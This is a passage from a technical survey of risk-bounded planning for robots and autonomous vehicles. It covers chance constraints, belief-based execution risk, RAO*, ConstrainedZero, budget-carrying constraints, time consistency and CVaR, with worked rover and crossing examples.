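Some planners limit only the risk at each step, which does not by itself limit the risk of the whole path. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the probability of hitting any obstacle at each moment. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) checks the worst-case probability at each step when the planner doesn't know the distribution of the disturbances.

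Another approach is to draw a tube around the planned path that is wide enough to contain the robot for the entire run with probability 1 − δ. If the tube touches no obstacle, the path's collision probability is at most δ. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) shows that using Boole's inequality over T steps changes a log(1/δ) term under a square root in the tube's width to log(T/δ). This makes the tube at most 58% wider when δ = 0.01 and T = 1,000. Summing over steps does not work in continuous time, which has infinitely many moments. *Trajectory Optimization of Stochastic Systems under Chance Constraints via Set Erosion* (2025) addresses that case by shrinking the safe region and planning as if there were no randomness.

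A tube can also be built from recorded errors. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) gives each recorded run a single score, which could be its largest deviation from the plan, and sets the tube's width from the distribution of these scores. A run with errors at 100 consecutive steps then counts as one failure, whereas separate limits for each step would count it 100 times.

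Sample-based guarantees require a lot of data when the permitted risk is small. In *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (2026), the planner must subtract an error allowance from the permitted risk, and halving that allowance requires four times as many samples. For 100 combinations of constraint and time step, at 99% confidence, an allowance of 0.01 requires about 50,000 samples. The certificate can't be much tighter without further assumptions about the distribution.

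Assuming the wrong distribution can be worse than using a loose bound. *Analytic Non-Gaussian Confidence Boundary Method for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Control* (2026) required a vehicle's final state to meet several constraints, each with probability 0.99. When the planner modeled the banana-shaped distribution of final states, 98.3% of simulated runs met all the constraints, compared with 92.2% when it used a standard linear approximation.

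*Solving Stochastic Constraints by Oracle-based Gradient Descent and Interval Arithmetic* (2026) certifies the probability that a path meets all its constraints together, without adding up separate risks. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single values, makes the result a guaranteed lower bound. In 12 planning problems, the certified probability of success was above 0.99 in ten and above 0.96 in the other two. These problems were small, with four to six steps and at most four obstacles.

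## Updating on survival when the state is hidden

A robot following a policy can respond to what it learns during the run, including the fact that it hasn't failed yet. The usual model for an agent that can't see its state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends the MDP with a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has to infer its state from the observations it receives.

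Its belief b(s) is the probability that it is in state s, given everything it has done and observed. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′) · Σ T(s′|s,a) · b(s).

The sum uses the transition probabilities T to predict where the agent is now. Multiplying by O(o|s′), the probability of the observation in state s′, gives more weight to states where the observation is more likely. The symbol ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

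Suppose a rover is about to take two steps on the same kind of ground, which is dangerous with probability 0.2. On dangerous ground, the rover fails at each step with probability 0.5, and on firm ground it never fails. A sensor reads "soft" 80% of the time on dangerous ground and 10% of the time on firm ground. A soft reading before the first step would raise the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08) = 0.67, and a firm reading would lower it to 0.05.

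### Survival as evidence

Without the sensor, the first step has a risk of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A planner that still used 0.2 as the probability of danger at the second step would also give that step a risk of 0.1, for a total of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The correct total is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, because only a rover on dangerous ground can fail, and it does so within two steps with probability 0.75.

Imagine 1,000 such rovers, 200 of them on dangerous ground. The first step destroys 100 of those, leaving 900 rovers, 100 of them on dangerous ground. A rover that has survived one step therefore has a 100/900 = 0.111 probability of being on dangerous ground. The second step destroys another 50, bringing the total destroyed to 150.

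A belief updated on survival in this way is called a safe belief. To calculate it, a planner sets the probability of every failure state to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Surviving one step can also raise the probability of failing at a later one. Suppose exactly one of ten squares contains a mine, and the rover has to cross all ten. Each square has a risk of 0.1 at the outset, so multiplying the survival chances gives a total risk of about 0.65. The true risk is 1, because the rover has to cross the mined square, and each square it crosses safely makes the remaining ones more likely to contain the mine. The walls on opposite sides of a path had the same effect.

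If a rover would detect its own failure, then still being able to drive is an observation, and the ordinary belief update already accounts for it. But a drone may drift into forbidden airspace without detecting it, so its ordinary belief should include the possibility that it has already failed. The planner then needs the ordinary belief to predict what the drone will observe and a separate safe belief to calculate the remaining risk.

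### Execution risk from a belief

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived execution risk for POMDPs. In the notation used so far, a policy that takes action a from a safe belief b has

er(b) = r(b,a) + (1 − r(b,a)) · Σ p(o) · er(b_o).

Here r(b,a) is the immediate risk averaged over the states in b. The sum is over the possible observations, p(o) is the probability that an agent that has survived the action observes o, and b_o is its safe belief afterwards. Santana and colleagues attach the risk to states instead of actions, so their first term is the probability that the agent is already in a failure state, but the total is the same for an agent that starts out safe.

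For the rover without a sensor, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0556 = 0.15, where 0.0556 is half of 0.111.

Suppose the rover reads its sensor between the two steps. Of the rovers that survive the first step, 17.8% get a soft reading. Half of those are on dangerous ground, so the risk of the second step after a soft reading is 0.25. After a firm reading, it is 0.0135. If the rover takes the second step regardless of the reading, the total risk is still 0.15, because the reading alone doesn't change it. If the rover stops after a soft reading, the total risk falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.822 × 0.0135 = 0.11, although half of the rovers that stop are on firm ground and could have continued safely.

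The observation probabilities must also come from the survivors. If failed rovers keep sending readings, 24% of all rovers report soft ground after the first step, compared with 17.8% of the survivors. Using 24% in the formula would give a total risk of 0.163 instead of 0.15. Zhitnikov and Indelman correct this with importance sampling, which here would weight each soft reading by 0.74 and each firm reading by 1.08.

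### Searching over beliefs with RAO*

Santana and colleagues also introduced RAO*, short for "risk-bounded AO*", which searches a tree of beliefs for the best deterministic policy within a risk limit. The tree branches on each action the agent could choose and each observation it could then receive.

RAO* doesn't have to explore the whole tree. For unexplored parts, it uses an estimate of reward that is never too low and an estimate of risk that is never too high. It repeatedly finds the policy that looks best under these estimates, explores further along that policy, and updates the estimates. The search can stop when the best-looking policy has no unexplored parts left, because the alternatives look no better even under optimistic estimates.

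The risk estimate also allows RAO* to discard actions early. Suppose the rover's limit is 0.12. The first step uses 0.1, so the survivors may have an average risk of at most (0.12 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.022. The most that any one observation o may use is

[0.022 − Σ p(o′) · (lowest possible risk after o′)] / p(o),

where the sum covers the other observations. The rover can always stop, so the lowest possible risk after either reading is 0. After a soft reading, the second step may therefore have a risk of up to 0.022/0.178 = 0.125. Its actual risk is 0.25, so RAO* discards it. After a firm reading, the allowance is 0.027 and the step's risk is 0.0135, so the step remains available.

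An action that passes this test may still lead to a policy that exceeds the limit. If the limit is 0.145, the allowance after a soft reading rises to 0.281, and the second step passes whichever reading the rover gets. But a rover that takes the second step in both cases has a total risk of 0.15. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that a planner must therefore check the remaining actions again after pruning, which takes more computation.

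RAO* also depends on good estimates, which Vulcan doesn't need. Ayton and Williams note that these estimates can be hard to find in an unfamiliar environment, and that in the worst case RAO* may go through every possible policy. Stopping it early is also risky. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, an unfinished RAO* search accepts a policy that exceeds its risk limit.

Santana and colleagues tested RAO* on power supply restoration and on planning for autonomous science agents. In *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk*, Santana built RAO* into a larger system that also schedules activities of uncertain length.

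### RAO* in traffic

*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) used RAO* for a simulated self-driving car. The hidden part of the state was the other drivers' intentions. The planner inferred these from the drivers' recent movements, using a model learned from human driving, and replanned after each maneuver.

In one test, the car had to turn left in front of an oncoming car that might or might not slow down. In the other, it had to overtake slower cars on a two-lane road. Huang and colleagues ran each planner 1,000 times. The cautious planner in the table assumed that the other drivers were equally likely to make any maneuver. In the left-turn test, the risky planner assumed that the oncoming car would always slow down.

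| Planner | Left turn: success | Left turn: time | Lane change: success | Lane change: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 9.60 s | 100% | 26.74 s |
| Risky | 56.8% | 4.80 s | 28.6% | 19.20 s |
| RAO*, limit 0.1% | 100% | 8.64 s | 100% | 24.67 s |
| RAO*, limit 1% | | | 99.8% | 23.19 s |

Updating the belief about the other drivers cut the time by 8% to 10%, with no failures in 1,000 runs. That is too few runs to confirm that the failure rate is within the 0.1% limit, since a planner that failed 0.3% of the time would still have a 5% chance of having none.

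In the lane-change test, the planner looked only two maneuvers ahead, so the limit applied to those two maneuvers and not to the whole drive. With three other cars, planning that far took 0.191 seconds, just under the 0.2 seconds available. To save time, Huang and colleagues treated predicted events with a probability below 0.0001 as impossible, which removed about 90% of the possible maneuver states. Ten such events could together use up almost all of a 0.1% limit.

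### Limits on individual beliefs

An agent can meet a chance constraint on average even if one possible observation would leave it in extreme danger. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore propose a constraint on the agent's beliefs. With probability at least 1 − ε, every belief during the run must assign at least a chosen probability to the agent being safe.

Suppose the rover can't tell whether it has failed, and that failed rovers keep sending readings. After the first step, a rover with a soft reading is still safe with probability 0.67, and one with a firm reading with probability 0.97. The average, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is 0.9, so the step satisfies a chance constraint that allows a risk of 0.1. If every belief must give at least a 90% probability of safety, the step is ruled out because of the soft reading. If beliefs may miss that requirement with probability up to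 ε, setting ε to 0.25 would allow the step, because only 24% of readings are soft.

The result depends on what the rover can observe. If it always knew whether it had failed, each belief would be either completely safe or completely unsafe. With ε = 0, it could take no risk. With a larger ε, the constraint would be the same as an ordinary chance constraint with a limit of ε. A better sensor can therefore make an action unacceptable even though the action is no more dangerous.

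The new constraint is easier to check during a search. If ε is 0, the planner can discard an action as soon as it leads to one belief below the required level, and the remaining actions need no further test on the sampled observations. If ε is above 0, the planner can often decide before examining every sampled sequence of observations. With 100 sequences and ε = 0.1, it can accept a policy after 90 pass or reject it after 11 fail.

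Zhitnikov and Indelman also consider it a drawback that a chance constraint becomes harder to meet as the planning horizon grows. Their own constraint applies the same required level to each belief, however many there are. But a limit on the whole run should become harder to meet, since a longer run gives the agent more chances to fail. The belief constraint has the same weakness as a per-step limit, because every belief can be 99% safe on a long run that will probably fail.

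It may also lose track of earlier failures, because it uses ordinary beliefs. Suppose a robot is unsure of its position, and some of its possible paths pass through a wall. Once those paths are past the wall, the positions on them count as safe again.

A constraint on beliefs can, however, cover things that a failure probability leaves out. Two beliefs may both give a robot a 5% chance of being inside an obstacle, but by a centimeter in one and a meter in the other. Zhitnikov and Indelman can distinguish the two by limiting the average depth over the worst cases.

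### Collisions with one and two steps of lookahead

Zhitnikov and Indelman compared the constraints by simulating a robot that had to pass an obstacle on the way to a goal. The robot estimated its position from noisy beacon readings and replanned before each of its 21 moves. They ran every setting 50 times.

When the planner looked one step ahead and required a safety level of 0.9, the robot collided in 2 runs with the belief constraint and in 19 with the chance constraint. At a required level of 0.7, the counts were 7 and 39. The results were similar when the robot had to follow a moving target, with 3 and 23 collisions at a level of 0.9. The belief constraint also kept the robot farther from its goal on average.

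We can infer little from these differences about chance constraints that cover a whole run. A planner that accepts a 10% risk at each of 21 moves could fail in up to 89% of runs without exceeding its per-move limit.

With two steps of lookahead, the difference in collisions largely disappeared. At a required level of 0.7, the planner with the belief constraint had 12 collisions, and two planners with a chance constraint had 11 and 13. The first of these two used importance sampling to keep the ordinary and safe beliefs consistent. The second saved time by using safe beliefs for the rewards as well, which is an approximation.

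Zhitnikov and Indelman also tried relaxing the chance constraint as the horizon grew, to offset the effect they had criticized. At the 0.7 level, this increased collisions from 11 to 20 for one planner and from 13 to 24 for the other.

The belief constraint had a clearer advantage in speed. At a level of 0.9, planning took 360 seconds in total, compared with 1,899 seconds for the importance-sampling planner and 445 for the approximate one.

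### Stopping the search at any time

The planner in those tests examines a fixed number of observations after every action, so its tree grows very quickly with the horizon. Zhitnikov and Indelman later introduced a Monte Carlo tree search that samples the tree selectively and deletes an action as soon as a belief breaks the constraint. If the search stops early, every action still in the tree meets the constraint for all the beliefs explored so far. As with Vulcan, there is no guarantee for the parts of the tree that the search hasn't reached.

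They also apply the constraint to the belief between an action and the next observation, which can reveal a danger that the sampled observations have missed. If the search samples only reassuring observations, the belief after each one may satisfy the constraint even though the belief before the observation, which averages over all possible observations, violates it.

Zhitnikov and Indelman's 2025 version includes a planner that uses safe beliefs, so the planner no longer treats a robot as safe after it has passed through an obstacle. They also criticize planners that apply a limit only at the start of each planning session, since the robot will face the same limit again when it replans.

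### Learning the failure probability

The planners above calculate risk by searching ahead through the tree, which takes a lot of computation on long tasks. For ConstrainedZero, Moss and colleagues train a neural network that replaces the deeper part of this search. The network receives a summary of the belief, such as its mean and spread, and estimates the future reward, which actions are promising, and the probability of failure. It learns to estimate the failure probability from simulated runs, in which each belief is labeled with whether the agent failed from that point on.

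The planner combines the immediate risk p with the estimated future risk p′ by the formula given earlier, with an added factor δ:

p + δ(1 − p)p′.

If δ is below 1, distant failures count for less, so the result may be well below the true failure probability. At δ = 0.95, a failure that is certain to occur 50 steps away adds only about 0.08 to the result.

Moss and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent. The formula is still exact without that assumption if δ = 1 and p′ is the risk for agents that have survived the current step. But their belief update doesn't include a separate step for survival. If p′ came from a belief that ignored survival, the rover's total would be 0.19 again. Leaving out the separate step probably mattered little in two of their three tests, where the agent could fail only at the end of a run.

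### A threshold that moves during the search

ConstrainedZero gives each belief its own threshold for an action's estimated failure probability F. With a fixed limit, poor estimates early in the search might rule out every action. The threshold starts at the target Δ₀. It rises by η(1 − Δ₀) when the search tries an action with F above the threshold and falls by ηΔ₀ otherwise, where η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 0.01 and η = 0.1, the threshold rises by 0.099 or falls by 0.001.

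The threshold stays between the lowest and highest F among the actions tried at that belief. When choosing an action, the planner uses the higher of the threshold and the target. At least one action is therefore always available, but its estimated risk may exceed the target.

The rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method with guarantees about how often values fall outside a moving threshold. Here, the guarantees concern how often the actions tried in the search exceed the threshold, not how often the agent fails. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the achieved safety level may differ from the target.

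They tested ConstrainedZero on three tasks, with 100 runs each:

| Task | Target | Failure rate | Failure rate with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a position and stopping there | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Avoiding another aircraft | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

In the first task, the agent must stop near a certain point on a line, but it gets accurate position readings only far from that point, so it first has to move away to find out where it is. In the storage task, any leak counts as a failure.

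A threshold that can rise led to fewer failures than a fixed one. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed threshold does not account for the outcomes of the agent's actions. Another likely reason is that their selection rule gives a score of zero to every action above the threshold. If all actions are above it, the search has no guidance, and the network then learns from the resulting poor choices.

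The search also performed worse without the network's learned estimates, failing in 32% of the aircraft runs and in every storage run. In the first task, it met the target, but its average reward was 1.86, compared with 13.07 for the full planner.

Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero, an earlier planner that subtracts a penalty for failure from the reward. They tried penalties between 10 and 1,000 on the first task, and ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of reward and safety than BetaZero did with any of them. But with 100 runs, a 1% failure rate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the tests can't show reliably whether ConstrainedZero met its 1% targets.

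Zhitnikov and Indelman object that nobody knows how large the network's errors will be when the real world differs from the simulations. They add that an action that looks safe at first may look dangerous as the estimates improve. ConstrainedZero then stops choosing it but leaves its earlier results in the averages.

### Monitoring a system with unknown choices

A belief can also be used to warn of danger in a system that someone else controls. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) studies a monitor that receives only a trace of observations. Each state has a known risk, such as the probability of a crash in the near future, and the monitor estimates the risk of the current, hidden state.

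Some choices in the system have no known probabilities. Suppose a human operator sends the rover down one of two tracks, and the monitor can't observe which. The ground is dangerous with probability 0.1 on track A and 0.4 on track B. After a soft reading, these probabilities rise to 0.47 on A and 0.84 on B, so the next step has a risk of 0.24 on A or 0.42 on B. The two risks can't be averaged without probabilities for the operator's choice, so the monitor reports the highest risk consistent with the trace, 0.42.

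After one such choice the monitor has two beliefs to update, and after 20 it could have more than a million. Junges and colleagues reduce the number by dropping any belief that is a mixture of others, since its risk lies between theirs. This helps in practice, but the number may still grow exponentially with the length of the trace.

They instead expand the model over the length of the trace and directly calculate the highest possible risk given those observations. The monitor then needn't store the separate beliefs, and the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the length of the trace.

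## Limits that hold at the start and limits that hold at every step

With a limit of 0.08 on the whole run, the robot at the crossing may follow the squeezing policy, which fails with probability 0.0739. But once it has crossed safely and reached narrow, the remaining risk of squeezing is 0.10. A planner that replans from there with the same limit will make the robot wait, even though the original plan allowed for everything that has happened.

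In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) call a policy time consistent if it is optimal at the start and the rest of it remains optimal at every later step, whatever has happened so far. Optimal policies have this property in an MDP with rewards and no limit. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and it lets a planner work backward from the end of a run. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) shows that optimal policies can lose time consistency when a limit on a probability or an expected value is added and every later problem uses the same limit.

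Wang and Gros point out that a plan that meets its limit at the start guarantees a limit on the remaining risk only on average, not in any particular state. For robots that survive the crossing, the remaining risk averages 0.055, but it is 0.01 in the clear state and 0.10 in the narrow state.

### A rover in a cave

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives a more troubling example, in which the limit applies to expected cost instead of failure probability. A rover must go through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward, but it is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. The expected cost of the run must not exceed 5. The rover has a sensor that detects whether A is rocky and is right 80% of the time. The expected cost of taking A is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after the opposite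 reading. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that always takes A has an expected cost of exactly 5.

In a simplified version of the problem, Ho and colleagues show that always taking A is the best policy, with a reward of 12. Half the time, this policy sends the rover into a tunnel with an expected cost of 8, even though the rover could still turn to one that keeps it within the limit. They call this "stochastic self-destruction". The agent plans to exceed the limit on some runs to earn more reward, and lower-cost runs bring the average back down. Better algorithms can't prevent this, because the policy is optimal for the problem as stated. Forbidding randomization doesn't help either, because the policy is already deterministic.

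Replanning avoids the high-cost tunnel but lowers the reward. After a rocky reading, a planner that still has its full allowance of 5 will switch to tunnel B. The rover would have earned more, a reward of 10, by choosing B at the start. When Ho and colleagues tested a planner on this example, it earned 12.00 by keeping to its original plan and 6.12 by replanning at every step.

### A budget for every history

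Ho and colleagues propose a limit that applies after every history the policy can produce. The agent starts with a budget d equal to the original limit. Each action a, taken with belief b, reduces the budget by its expected cost C(b,a):

d(h′) = (d(h) − C(b,a)) / γ.

The discount factor γ gives later costs less weight. At every point, the expected cost of the rest of the run must be at most d. Any unused budget carries forward, but the agent can't transfer it from one branch to another. After a rocky reading, the rover's budget is still 5, so it can't enter a tunnel with an expected cost of 8.

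To apply the same rule to failure probability, a planner can subtract each action's immediate risk from the limit. With a limit of 0.08, the robot has 0.06 left after crossing, whichever state it reaches. That is enough to go from clear but not to squeeze. Squeezing would require a limit of at least 0.12, the sum of the immediate risks of crossing and squeezing, so this rule is nearly as strict here as the ser check.

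Randomized policies have no advantage under this rule. With an ordinary limit, a coin toss between a high-risk action and a low-risk one may be acceptable because the risks average out. Here, the two actions lead to different histories, and each history has to stay within its own limit. Both actions must therefore be acceptable on their own, so the planner loses nothing by always taking the one with the higher reward. Ho and colleagues apply this argument at every history to prove that, if any policy meets the limits, some deterministic policy is optimal.

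They also prove that Bellman's principle holds again if the state includes the remaining budget. The belief and the budget together determine what the agent may do next, regardless of what it would have done on other branches. Their algorithm, ARCS, searches a tree of belief-budget pairs and discards any pair from which every continuation would exceed the budget. ARCS may never finish on some problems, but if it does, its policy meets every limit and comes within a chosen margin of the best reward.

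The table compares ARCS with a planner that applies the limit only at the start, with and without replanning. It gives the average reward, followed by the share of runs in which the budget d became negative.

| Test problem | Limit at start | Limit at start, replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger behind a door | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
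| Rock sampling, small | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, medium | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, large | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Larger cave | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

The percentages measure how often a policy that is acceptable on average exceeds the stricter budget. They don't mean that the first planner broke its own limit, which applied only to the average. In the larger cave, the first planner's rover took the rocky tunnel 51% of the time even after observing rocks.

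ARCS earned 36% to 39% less than the first planner in the small and large rock-sampling problems and the larger cave. Ho and colleagues describe its rewards as generally competitive, which is fair for the medium rock-sampling problem. Slow search may explain part of ARCS's shortfall. When they raised the limit on the medium problem high enough that it no longer mattered, ARCS could guarantee a reward of only 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, compared with 24.0 for the other planner.

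Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set a separate limit for each state instead of carrying a budget forward. Whenever the agent reaches a state, its expected discounted cost from then on must stay within that state's limit. One of their motivating cases is a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people. They argue that the robot's collision risk from that point should be acceptable, however low the risk looked when it set out. In the crossing example, the designer could set a limit of 0.08 at the start and 0.05 in narrow, which would rule out squeezing. If nobody is nearby, the designer could instead allow 0.10 in narrow.

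The best policy under such limits may have to depend on how the agent reached a state. Gan and Mandal describe an agent that starts in one of two states, each with probability 0.5, and then moves to a third, where it can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The first starting state has a cost limit of 0, and the other two states have a limit of 1. An agent that remembers where it started can take the action on half of its runs, while one that considers only its current state can never take it.

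Memory also makes the planning problem easier, even though the number of histories can grow exponentially. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, but their algorithm computes a near-optimal policy with memory in polynomial time. It finds which combinations of expected reward and cost are achievable from each state. The agent then remembers only one such combination, as its target for the rest of the run, and updates it at every step.

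### The case for a limit at the start only

A limit at the start gives the designer the guarantee they asked for. If the designer accepts a failure rate of 8%, the squeezing policy meets the limit, and making the robot wait gives up reward for unrequested safety. Wang and Gros interpret their mission-wide guarantee this way, as the share of missions that will succeed in the long run.

A limit on every branch, like a limit on individual beliefs, depends on what the agent can observe. Without a sensor, the rover would face an expected cost of 5 in tunnel A, and the budget rule would let it enter.

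For a fleet of uncrewed probes, the average failure rate is probably what matters, so a limit at the start seems sufficient. Such a limit is harder to defend when different branches put different people at risk. Someone standing beside the narrow passage faces a 10% chance of an accident whenever the robot goes through it, and safer runs in other branches do not reduce that risk.

### Three ways to update the limit

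A planner that replans during a run has to decide how much risk to allow for the rest of it. Suppose the limit was Δ and the agent has just survived an action with immediate risk r. The planner could keep the limit at Δ, subtract the risk already taken to get Δ − r, or renormalize to account for survival:

(Δ − r) / (1 − r).

Applying the original limit to each new plan gives no useful bound on the total risk. A plan can put all of the allowed risk on its next action and contain only safe actions after that, but the next plan can replace those safe actions with another risky one. Ten actions with an 8% risk each give a 57% chance of failure overall.

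*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for planners that look only a few steps ahead. Suppose the designer allows a 1% risk over 100 steps and the planner looks ten steps ahead, so each plan gets a tenth of that, 0.1%. Each plan can assign its whole 0.1% to the first step, which is the only one the vehicle carries out before replanning. The total risk over the 100 steps may then reach nearly 10%.

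Subtracting each action's risk from the budget keeps the total failure probability within Δ, by Boole's inequality. The rule is slightly too strict. For example, spreading a budget of 0.08 over many small risks gives a total failure probability of only about 0.077. Some shields track risk in a similar way, and Huang and colleagues use the rule to plan for self-driving vehicles. Each of their plans has to leave enough of the budget for an emergency stop, and the vehicle stops if no plan fits. For driving with no fixed end, the designer can add a small amount to the budget at every step. Huang and colleagues tested the method in simulation and ran it on an autonomous truck.

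Renormalizing, as RAlph does, uses the allowance exactly. After the crossing, the new limit is (0.08 − 0.02)/0.98 = 0.0612. If the planner applies that limit in both clear and narrow, the robot has to wait. Applying it in both is equivalent to requiring every route to have a sequence failure probability of at most 0.08.

But the original limit only requires the *average* remaining risk to be at most 0.0612. Half the survivors reach clear, where they need just 0.01, so the other half can take a risk of up to 2 × 0.0612 − 0.01 = 0.1124 in narrow, which is enough to squeeze. RAO* uses the same calculation to decide which actions to discard. Zhitnikov and Indelman, who apply one safety level at every depth of their search tree, say nobody had settled how the level should change with depth. For a limit on the whole run, depth alone can't determine the level, since clear and narrow are equally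 deep and can have different limits.

Wang and Gros avoid dividing the allowance again. Their planner looks up how likely the old plan is to fail from the current state and requires the new plan to be no riskier. This sets the limit at 0.10 in narrow and 0.01 in clear, and replanning can never raise the total risk above that of the first plan. The planner always has a plan that meets the new limit, because the old plan does. If the first plan was safer than required, the planner can loosen later limits slightly to use up the difference. Here, it could raise the limit in narrow to 0.106.

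| Rule, with Δ = 0.08 | Limit in narrow | Action in narrow | Highest total risk over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 0.08 | wait | 0.57 |
| Subtract | 0.06 | wait | 0.08 |
| Renormalize, same limit on each branch | 0.0612 | wait | 0.08 |
| Renormalize, divide between branches | 0.1124 | squeeze | 0.08 |
| Use the old plan's risk | 0.10 | squeeze | same as the first plan |

### Making the limit part of the state

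Dividing the limit between branches makes the original plan time consistent if the planner treats the remaining limit as part of the state. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) proves this for a limit on an expected value at the end of a run. The planner works backward over every combination of state and limit. At each step, it chooses an action and how much of the limit to pass on to each possible outcome.

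This is much harder in continuous space, where an action has infinitely many possible outcomes and each may need its own allowance. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) gives an exact method for a limit on the whole mission, but the variable it adds to the state is itself a function, which Wang and Gros acknowledge makes the problem significantly more challenging. The 2010 work on dynamic consistency has the same difficulty because it replaces the state with a probability distribution over possible states.

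A fixed penalty for failure avoids the inconsistency but has the drawbacks described earlier. Wang and Gros show that ordinary backward planning works if the penalty is proportional to the failure probability. With any penalty below 50, the robot should squeeze whether the planner starts from the crossing or from narrow.

### Value at risk and CVaR

The measures so far count every failure equally. If some failures are worse than others, a planner can instead look at the total cost Z of a run. The value at risk at level α is the lowest cost that a run exceeds with probability at most α. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. It equals the lowest value, over all thresholds τ, of

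τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)] / α.

Suppose that out of 100 equally likely runs, 90 have a cost of 0, six have a cost of 10 and four have a cost of 100. At α = 0.05, the value at risk is 10, because only four runs have a higher cost. The CVaR is the average cost of the five worst runs, (4 × 100 + 10)/5 = 82. If the four worst runs each have a cost of 1,000 instead, the value at risk is still 10, but the CVaR rises to 802.

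Shapiro and Li prove that an arbitrarily small chance of an extreme loss can increase CVaR by any amount, whereas value at risk changes little as long as that chance is below α. This makes CVaR hard to estimate from unreliable data. But the sensitivity may be an advantage for safety, since a designer usually wants to know about rare disasters.

A chance constraint is a limit on value at risk. If a failed run has a loss of 1 and any other run has a loss of 0, the value at risk at level Δ is 0 exactly when the failure probability is at most Δ. At a level of 0.08, the squeezing policy has a value at risk of 0 from the start but 1 from narrow, which is the same inconsistency as before.

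CVaR has the same problem. Suppose the crossing is safe and the robot can only lose time. It reaches clear or narrow with equal probability, and it loses no time in clear. In narrow, squeezing has a 20% chance of losing ten minutes, and waiting always loses three. Let α be 0.5. At the start, the worst half of the runs are the ones through narrow, where squeezing loses two minutes on average and waiting loses three, so the robot should plan to squeeze. But if the planner recalculates CVaR in narrow, the worst half of the squeezes lose four minutes on average, so waiting looks better.

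The planner can fix this by changing the level during the run. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) writes the level at each step as the previous level multiplied by a factor that depends on what has happened. All the runs through narrow belong to the worst half, so the factor there is 2 and the level rises from 0.5 to 1. At that level, CVaR is the ordinary average, and squeezing is again the preferred action. The planner can also fix the threshold τ and track how much of it remains after the costs so far. According to *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), one extra state variable is enough for most common risk measures, but the right variable depends on the measure.

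### Nested risk measures

A nested risk measure avoids the inconsistency by applying CVaR one step at a time, starting from the last step. In narrow, squeezing scores 4 and waiting scores 3. At the start, clear and narrow are equally likely, so the worst half is narrow alone, and the two policies again score 4 and 3. The planner chooses to wait, and makes the same choice when it reaches narrow.

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines time consistency for risk measures themselves. A measure is time-consistent if, whenever two plans have the same cost now and the first is no riskier than the second from the next step on, the first is also no riskier now. Under some basic conditions, any measure with this property must have a nested form.

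*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that the resulting scores are hard to interpret. The squeezing policy loses ten minutes on 10% of runs, and its nested score of 4 is the average over the worst quarter of runs, although the designer chose a level of one half. Over ten steps, nesting at this level can put all the weight on the worst 0.1% of runs. The score also depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. If the same 10% chance of losing ten minutes were resolved in a single step, the score would be 2.

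No choice of measure avoids this trade-off completely. Coherent risk measures are a standard class that includes CVaR. Shapiro and Li cite a result that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of total cost, only the expected value and the worst case can be split exactly into measures of the same kind for each step. If the measure doesn't have to be coherent, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also includes the entropic risk measure, which averages an exponential function of the total cost, among those that can be split this way.

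Nesting doesn't guarantee that every optimal policy is time consistent either, because CVaR ignores differences outside the worst fraction. Suppose the robot waits in narrow but also wastes two minutes in clear. The policy's nested score is still 3, so it is optimal at the start, but it is not optimal once the robot has reached clear.

Time consistency also depends on how the planner measures risk at later steps. Shapiro and Li show how to construct later measures that make almost any policy time consistent, as long as no other policy is better in every outcome. They do this by considering only outcomes in which the policy does at least as well as the alternatives, so a policy can be time consistent without being safe.

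## Verifying a policy by probabilistic model checking

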